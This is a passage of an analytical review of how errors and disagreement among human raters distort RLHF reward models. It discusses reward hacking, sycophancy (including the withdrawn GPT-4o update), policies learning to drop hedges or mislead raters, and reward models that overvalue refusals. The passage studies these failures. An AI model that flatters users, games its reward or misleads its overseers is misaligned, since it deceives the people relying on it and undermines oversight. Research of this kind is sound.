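If both rates equal $e$, this is the formula for random flips. If they differ, the errors can create a preference that nobody has. When people would be indifferent on reflection, so that $P$ is one half, the observed preference is off by $(\nu-\mu)/2$. Suppose A is plain and B is polished, with $\mu=0.2$ and $\nu=0.1$. Then 15% of the labels are wrong, the plain answer wins 45% of the time, and the reward model scores the polished answer 0.20 higher. Random flips at a 20% rate would make more labels wrong but leave the two scores equal.

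A larger difference between the two error rates can reverse a true preference. Suppose A is correct but plain, B is wrong but polished, and people would choose A 80% of the time if they checked. If half of those who would choose A are misled into choosing B, and 5% of the rest wrongly choose A, then A wins $0.5\times0.8+0.05\times0.2$, or 41%, of its comparisons. The score gap changes from +1.39 to −0.36. More data with the same error rates would only make the reward model's estimate of this wrong gap more precise, and a policy that learned to write polished falsehoods would score well.

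Rater errors on hard questions can weaken the reward for correctness even when they favour neither answer. If raters misjudge correctness 5% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, an 80% preference for the correct answer produces a reward difference of 1.21 log-odds on easy questions but only 0.24 on hard ones. Raters can still see formatting clearly on hard questions. If they prefer answers with a summary 60% of the time, including one adds 0.41, which is more than being correct adds on those questions.

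Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, similarly attribute over-optimisation to noisy human labels interacting with neural networks' tendency to rely on shortcuts such as length. Their method builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, so that the reward model has fewer incidental features to rely on. They report that this reduces over-optimisation, though the method doesn't estimate error rates.

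### Memorised labels

The formula for random flips assumes that errors average out, which happens only if the reward model has to treat similar comparisons alike. A large network can also memorise a single comparison. If the pair is mislabelled, the network can lower its loss by giving a high score to some quirk of the worse answer. Although the errors were random across the dataset, the model then overrates similar answers that share the quirk, and optimisation might find them.

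Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so the usual single pass through the data gives some protection against memorising wrong labels. Pan and colleagues trained a small network on a fixed language model's features for up to 600 passes, stopping early if validation performance stopped improving. Memorisation is a greater risk in that setting, and some of the benefit of their method may come from preventing it.

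They are right that the expected loss is a weighted average of the loss on true labels and the loss on false ones, but this doesn't imply their further claim that ordinary training inevitably makes a reward model memorise errors. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the score that minimises the average is the compressed score from the formula above, which still puts the better answer first. The false labels outweigh the true ones only where more than half of the labels are wrong.

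### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

The method that Pan and colleagues propose, SelectiveRM, leaves out labels that look inconsistent. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. One set contains the labelled answers and the other contains the reward model's predictions. Matching answer $i$ to prediction $j$ costs

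$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a numerical representation of an answer's meaning, $r_i$ is the label, $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and $\ell$ measures the difference between them. A label is expensive to match if the reward model predicts something else for similar answers. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data and leaves the most expensive labels out of that training step. It sets the share to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the error rate.

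With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier results in the comparison were 0.275 and 0.752, so earlier methods already achieved most of the improvement. All three test datasets had few flags. Pan and colleagues didn't try the method on HH-RLHF, where it would leave out 39% of the labels, many of which may be correct.

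SelectiveRM assumes that similar answers deserve similar scores and that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that it may fail if the errors resemble a genuine pattern. In the example of the polished falsehood, 59% of the labels favour the wrong answer, so the correct labels are the inconsistent ones, and removing them would strengthen the error.

CleanRM keeps every label and corrects the loss instead. It needs a small set of labels known to be right, which developers might get from expert audits or repeated labelling. Pan and colleagues set aside 5% of the clean training data for this purpose. A second network estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ for each answer, and optimal transport adjusts the estimates until the corrected labels line up with the trusted ones on similar answers. If both rates are $e$, the corrected loss is

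$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\text{recorded label})-e\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2e}$$

At 20% flips, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite one. Its average over correct and reversed labels equals the loss on the true label, provided the error rates used are the true ones. The correction doesn't prevent memorisation. With a logistic loss, a network that fits individual labels can lower the corrected loss without limit by becoming more confident, because the subtracted term keeps growing.

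In their tests, Pan and colleagues added errors whose frequency varied from answer to answer. On HelpSteer, ordinary training gave an $R^2$ of −0.187, worse than predicting the average every time. CleanRM reached 0.343, against 0.286 for SelectiveRM and 0.291 for the best other method. When the researchers replaced the individual error rates with a single overall rate, CleanRM's $R^2$ fell to 0.100. A single rate is a poor correction for errors of this kind, though the errors were simulated to match CleanRM's assumptions about how they vary.

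Both groups of experiments included some policy training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers from 72.7% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. In separate tests, CleanRM raised it from 66.5% to 79.4% for Qwen3 8B.

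Both experiments tested safety after light training, and they provide little evidence about reward hacking. Policy training lasted only 20 steps, a length the researchers chose partly to avoid over-optimisation. The judge, another language model, counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, so a reward model that overvalued refusals would also have done well. Neither experiment measured length or sycophancy, or continued training until the reward score stopped tracking the quality of the answers.

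Both methods also assume that each answer has one true label. Pan and colleagues illustrate varying error rates with two suitable replies, one offering practical help and the other sympathy. They treat the practical reply as the true preference and count raters who choose sympathy as a source of noise. But those raters may have read both replies carefully and preferred the sympathetic one. If so, CleanRM would be correcting labels that were not wrong.

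## Disagreement between raters that is not error

Relabelling can correct a careless choice, but if a rater picks a long answer because they like long answers, relabelling replaces their taste with someone else's. To an auditor who prefers short answers, the rater's original label looks as wrong as an accidental one.

### Telling a mistake from a difference

Researchers can distinguish error from differences in preference by comparing how often raters contradict each other with how often they contradict themselves. Suppose all raters want the same things and each errs independently on 20% of comparisons. Two raters will then disagree on 32% of comparisons, and so will a single rater who labels the same comparisons twice. If different raters disagree on 45% while individual raters reverse themselves on only 10%, carelessness can't explain the gap.

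Records of who gave each label allow a cheaper check of whether raters differ by more than chance. If they share one taste and each judges 200 similar comparisons, most should choose the longer answer at a rate within about 7 percentage points of the group average. If some choose it 25% of the time and others 75%, they differ in some consistent way.

Raters may persistently disagree for reasons other than taste. Some may hold a false belief, so factual questions also need checking against a reference. Raters may also interpret the task differently, for example if some take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting. Their choices will be stable, and the remedy is to define the word.

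### What divides raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out why raters disagree. It uses the individual labels behind two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five raters who scored both answers from 1 to 5. The paper counts a comparison as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

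They then read samples of divided comparisons and sorted the likely causes into ten categories in four classes. Three of the researchers labelled 50 further examples from each dataset, which gave these shares:

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
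| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree on one comparison for several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater error.

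The table supports the conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because all ten categories describe the prompt or the answers, and none describes a rater who skimmed or clicked the wrong button. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, without asking the raters or having them label the comparisons again. In one of their examples, one answer has 356 words and the other has 53. A difference in taste is a plausible reason for a split vote there, but a careless vote would look the same in the data. The sample does show that raters could reasonably disagree about most of the divided comparisons. Comparisons with a factual mistake in one answer are the best candidates for correction, since a rater may have missed the mistake.

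Reward models' scores mostly fail to reflect this division. Zhang and colleagues trained models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. One model, trained to predict the 1-to-5 scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most called it a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points for divided comparisons, and it rose to 1.34 for those where raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

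The researchers found that, on MultiPref, a small score gap from a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing at identifying the strongly divided comparisons. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen divided comparison above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.458 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.438 for one trained on every individual label. A policy trained against either model would learn to favour one side of a divided question about as firmly as it learns to favour answers people agree on.

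Relabeling the data with a language model would not solve this. A language model prompted to judge MultiPref answers picked a winner in 73.8% of comparisons where raters were divided and 73.1% of those where they agreed. When raters were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the model chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Relabeling with this judge would replace the raters' disagreement about refusals with a preference for compliance.

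### One score for two groups

Suppose 60% of raters want brief answers and 40% want long ones, each group always chooses accordingly, and the instructions don't mention length. When a brief version of an answer is compared with a long one, the brief version wins 60% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.41 higher, the same gap as in the earlier example with summaries. The model applies that gap to everyone, and best-of-N would return the brief version every time. Yet every label correctly records what its rater wanted, so an audit would find no mistakes.

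Common ways of cleaning the data make the gap larger. If five raters label each comparison and the developers keep only the majority vote, brevity wins 68% of the votes and the gap grows to 0.77. If they treat the 40% as random error, the formula for flipped labels gives an estimated true preference $P$ that satisfies

$$0.6 = 0.4 + (1-2\times0.4)\,P$$

so $P=1$. The "corrected" data would imply that everybody wants brief answers.

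Even the direction of the preference depends on the mix of raters. Suppose the people who like long answers work twice as fast and so label twice as many comparisons each. They now supply 0.8 labels for every 0.6 from the others, the long version wins 57% of the time, and the gap becomes 0.29 in favour of length. The preference has reversed although nobody has changed their mind and no single label is responsible. Using a different recruitment agency could have the same effect. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which the demographic make-up of the raters changed the trained model's behaviour, and earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups.

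The majority's choice also doesn't necessarily do the most good. If a brief answer is worth one unit more than a long one to each person in a 60% majority, but three units less to everyone else, the average effect is $0.6\times1-0.4\times3$, or −0.6. Labels that record only the winner don't show how much each person gains or loses. Developers may still decide to serve the majority, but that decision is about whom the model is for and doesn't follow from the data.

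### Removing inconsistent raters

All of this assumes that raters have preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often may not. It draws on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

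The paper places responses on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no opinion, and they carry no information about values. Constructed preferences carry some, because people form them on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings. Measurement artefacts are a further category and come from misreading the task, as when a rater gives a high score to an answer that only repeats the prompt.

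Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in PRISM, where some people had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In one case, a person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They chose only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are. Scores may also be less stable than choices between answers, because a rater who is choosing doesn't have to use a 100-point scale the same way on different days.

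For the PluriHarms dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters from this dataset flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The details in their appendix imply smaller effects. They divided the raters at the median level of inconsistency, repeatedly drew groups of five, and recorded whether most of each group rated a prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the majority on 17 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure is probably the share on which the two halves disagree. The 13.2 points are also the difference between the two halves, so dropping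 one half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

A flipped majority shows that the remaining raters differ from the full group, but the removed raters weren't necessarily wrong. Dividing people by age, or even at random, would flip some prompts too, especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a few votes decide the majority. Comparing the result with random halves would show how many of the 17 flips are related to inconsistency.

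The measure of inconsistency raises a more basic doubt. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that rater's scores}}$$

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who reads each request closely might score five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and give five self-harm prompts the same set of scores, which produces a ratio slightly above 1. A rater who gives every privacy prompt 10 and every self-harm prompt 90, without considering the specific requests, has a ratio of 0. Both might repeat their scores exactly the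 next day, but the filter would remove the more careful rater.

Raters with low ratios also gave higher harm ratings overall (the correlation between the ratio and the mean rating was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. Strict raters who object to any mention of a sensitive topic would produce this pattern. Careless raters would also produce it to some extent, because random scores average 50 and would lower the mean of anyone who otherwise rates prompts as fairly harmful. Either way, a filter on this ratio selects stricter raters, and a reward model trained on their labels would probably favour more refusals.

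Evidence that the raters really hold different views is modest. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men and people who were more educated or liberal gave lower ones. These traits and others explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The rest could be personal values that the survey didn't capture, or noise. Having the removed raters score the same prompts again would help separate the two. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

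### What developers can do with divided comparisons

Keeping every rater's label, with an identifier for the rater, takes almost no extra effort and makes the other checks possible. HelpSteer2's original release left out the comparisons with high disagreement, so nobody could have studied them from the published data. But the benefit comes from using the identifiers, not just from keeping the labels, as the Bradley–Terry model trained on every label showed. On PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of those raters' harm judgements.

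Asking a rater the same question twice gives the most direct evidence of error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people return after three days to compare the same answers to their own past queries. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If every change were a reversal caused by independent errors, 68% would imply an error rate of 20%, but some changes may have been to "about the same". With so few people, the figure is rough.

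Stability also depends on the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. Developers therefore need to measure stability on their own task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank the other raters. With 20 repeats and 80% agreement, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points.

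A third option is to use a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one that predicts a mean and a variance, using every label and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about as often as the Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised the AUROC for finding strongly divided comparisons from 0.458 to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached an AUROC of 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy. These models can help choose which comparisons to send to more raters, but they make too many mistakes to be used alone to identify real disagreements.

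Later work has found limits to the mean-and-variance approach. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the probability that such a model gives to answer 1 beating answer 2:

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

Here $r$ is an answer's mean score, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by ten leaves $P$ unchanged, so comparisons that record only the winner can't determine the size of the variance. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the variances, so they can still be used to rank answers by how divisive they are, but not to measure the amount of disagreement.

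Fang and colleagues prove that adding two labels to each answer solves the problem. One label records whether the answer clears a low quality threshold, and the other records whether it clears a high one. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided preferences. But their extra labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the labels may reflect those models' biases.

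A normal distribution also has a single peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that raters' scores often form separate clusters, and proposes a model that can predict several peaks. For the raters divided over length, a single peak would fall between the two groups' scores, at a score neither group would give.

Clearer instructions can prevent some disagreements, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the rating guidelines reduced agreement between people from 0.81 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its own study of ten raters found a similar drop. So the wording of guidelines affects labels, but neither result shows that more specific guidelines would raise agreement.

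Instructions also determine what counts as a mistake. If the guidelines tell raters to choose the shorter of two equally complete answers, a rater who picks the longer one has made an error that developers can correct. Some people still prefer longer answers, but the developers have openly decided not to follow that preference.

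## Raters' preference for confident and flattering answers

Raters can agree with one another, repeat their own choices days later, and still prefer something the developers don't want. Suppose developers want answers that admit uncertainty, but every rater picks the more confident of two equally accurate answers 90% of the time. Two raters will then agree on 82% of comparisons, which looks like a sign of good data. A majority vote strengthens this kind of bias, as it did the preference for brief answers in the earlier example.

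Finding a bias in raters' judgments requires a standard from outside the labels, such as a known right answer or a written rule about what the developers want. Even with a standard, it is hard to tell whether raters are biased towards confident answers or answers that agree with the user. Confident answers are often more accurate and users are often right, so a rater who favours these answers may be judging well.

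### The penalty for hedging

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, sorted expressions of confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "maybe", and classed answers with neither as plain statements. They then used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. The openings, such as "I think it's", named no city, so the scores couldn't depend on whether the answer was right. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

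To see whether the model had learned this from raters, the researchers counted the same kinds of phrase in four datasets used to train it. They found that raters disliked hedging but did not favor emphasis. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while strengtheners appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners.

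These labels explain the direction of the penalty much better than its size. If the 9% is a difference in percentage points, plain text won about 54.5% of its comparisons with hedged text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of 0.18, but the reward model's gap was 5.89. Some of the reward model's gap may be an artefact of the test, because an answer that stops before naming a city is unlike anything in the training data.

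Pretraining is a less likely source here than it was for the one-word values that separated Llama from Gemma. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 used more weakeners than strengtheners, both as a base model and after supervised fine-tuning, while the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way. The versions of GPT-3 may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

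Raters also have some reason to prefer confident answers. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express their confidence, answers with strengtheners (expressions of certainty) were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) 32%. At those rates, if one answer of each kind is given to the same question, their errors are independent, and exactly one is right, it will be the confident one about 71% of the time. A rater who knew nothing else about the answers would do well to choose the confident one, and to do so more consistently than the raters in these datasets did.

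That argument holds only while hedges still mark the weaker answers. A policy that loses reward for hedging can raise its score by dropping the hedges from its wrong answers, and confidence then stops being a useful sign of accuracy. Readers are unlikely to notice. Participants in a trivia game treated answers with no hedge as confident ones, relying on plain statements 86% of the time, nearly as often as on expressions of certainty (89%), and on expressions of uncertainty less than 10% of the time.

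The effect also lasted. In another version of the game, the assistant was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, and its confidence matched its accuracy in the remaining 30. Participants made the right decision in 86% of those later rounds, compared with 98% for people whose assistant had started out underconfident.

### Varying confidence and correctness separately

An experiment can separate bias from a sensible use of confidence if it varies hedging and correctness independently. Fein and colleagues did this for five reward models: three from the second Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. They took questions with known answers from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in a direct form and in a form that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". For a reward model that is capable on the task,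 they argue, the scores $r$ should follow this order:

$$r(C)\;\ge\;r(C+U)\;\ge\;r(I+U)\;\ge\;r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ is the expression of uncertainty. A hedge should lower a correct answer's score, because it gives the reader less to go on, but not below the score of an incorrect answer. It should raise an incorrect answer's score.

All five reward models broke this order. When the correct answer was hedged, the rate at which they scored it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points (range 9.4 to 30.6). On school mathematics, the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one 0.7% of the time.

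The penalty for hedging would be more defensible if it were larger on questions that the reward model could answer, but in the Skywork models it was nearly the same whether or not they could answer the question. The Llama version scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form on every mathematics question, including those it got wrong.

OpenAssistant's model lost the least, 9.4 points, although it was already near chance on these questions. It scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A constant gap of 5.89 would have made that 100%, so the earlier test with unfinished answers probably overstated how heavily this model penalises hedging.

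Fein and colleagues then removed most of the penalty without retraining. For each reward model, they recorded the internal activations (the list of numbers from which the model computes its score) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $\mathbf p$ that represents hedging, scaled to length one. The correction takes that direction out of the activations $\mathbf h$ of every new answer before the model computes a score:

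$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}}=\mathbf h-\alpha\,(\mathbf p^\top\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

With the strength $\alpha$ set to 1, the accuracy lost to hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public benchmark, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models still usually scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer, and they now scored hedged answers higher on most of the other questions.

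A related test shows the risk of removing too much of a reward model's preference for confidence. The researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched the model's ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama. The Llama-based model's preference for confidence had partly tracked accuracy, so the correction also removed useful information.

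None of this identifies where the penalty came from, because Fein and colleagues studied finished reward models and didn't examine the comparisons behind them.

### How often people reward agreement

For flattery, the best-known evidence from the labels themselves comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge which answer in each pair was more truthful, more polite, closer to the user's stated beliefs, and so on for 23 features. They then predicted the raters' choices with a logistic regression:

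$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Each $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the regression's estimated weight for that feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of choices on held-out comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor under some conditions. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so between two otherwise equal answers, the one that matched the user's views won at most about 56% of the time. This corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of at most about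 0.24.

The regression can't show that raters were wrong to prefer those answers. If a user asks for a cheerful birthday poem, the answer that best fits the user's preferences is the better one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, addressed this by first asking whether the user deserved agreement. A language model labelled each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judges' on about 92% of test items.

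In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena votes and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from people in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, partly because they count ties, which were the most common result in all three datasets. When one answer in an HH-RLHF pair was more validating, it won 59% of the time, close to the 60% for summaries in the earlier example. Strong optimisation can amplify a gap of that size.

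The margins depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement most where it was usually appropriate, and hardly at all when the user's moral claim was invalid. This fits the researchers' conclusion that human feedback doesn't generally teach models to flatter. The Chatbot Arena results fit it less well, since the largest margin there was for validating people who were in the wrong. That figure may come from as few as 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Arena margin also rose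 with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Some of the difference may come from who does the rating. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own claims, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment's raters were recruited for their diverse values. People may enjoy validation more when it is directed at them. However, the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the rater's role.

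Raters can produce a sycophantic reward model even if they reward agreement only when the user is right. Suppose each comparison pairs an answer that agrees with the user with one that disagrees, users are right 80% of the time, and raters always choose the accurate answer. The agreeing answer then wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't check the facts will score agreeing answers 1.39 higher, and a policy trained on that score will agree with mistaken users as well. Relabelling would change nothing, because every label is already correct. The problem is that the dataset has too few comparisons in which the user is wrong.

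### Persuasive false answers

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they generated 4,096 sycophantic answers and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest, to get the most persuasive version. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred that answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

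People showed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

These crowdworkers probably chose the false answer because it convinced them. They are unlikely to have chosen it for validation, since they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, or at least hadn't stated them. The reward model's 45% is also hard to interpret as a preference for flattery, because the researchers ranked difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true. On the hardest items, a reward model from the same developer may have been unable to identify the right answer.

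Ignorance is only a partial explanation, however. In separate tests with best-of-N, Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant agreed. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. It could evidently distinguish many of the truthful answers from the flattering ones, but it gave truth too little weight without the request.

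To rule out ignorance as the cause, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model already gave the right answer the highest score. They then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models switched to it in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases. The older OpenAssistant model switched most often, but the Allen Institute's model also switched 58.3% of the time.

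The correction that worked for hedging failed for agreement with the user. Removing the direction for agreement from the Allen Institute's model reduced harmful switching on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, from 50% to 36%. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion led the model to fix its own mistakes, from 83% to 37%. On school mathematics, harmful switching increased. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals inside the model. One would expect this overlap if the user is usually right in the training data, although the researchers didn't test this explanation.

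A reward model may also be right to treat a user's opinion as evidence. To distinguish this from deference, *BASIL* (2025) presents a belief to a language model in several ways, including as a third party's view and as the user's. If the model's estimate shifts by the same amount in both cases, the model is treating the user like any other source. A larger shift when the view is the user's suggests sycophancy. *BASIL* also compares the estimates with those that Bayes' rule implies, to see whether the user's view made the model's reasoning worse. The same prompts could test a reward model.

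### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model involved a different kind of feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after ChatGPT had become noticeably more flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

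A thumbs-up records a reaction to a single answer, not a comparison between answers, and it comes from the person the answer flatters. If OpenAI's account is right, this signal received too much weight, and correcting labels in the comparisons behind the main signal would not have helped. Lambert instead suggests that the comparisons themselves may overweight support relative to accuracy.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company published no experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so their contribution is unknown. Memory could have contributed without any change in reward. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised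 inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as agreement between raters. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model. Asking users directly might not have revealed the problem either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

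### Rater error that grows with training

An error rate measured on one set of answers may not apply to another, because raters' mistakes depend on what they are reading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how rater error changes when the policy changes. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could check every rater's judgement.

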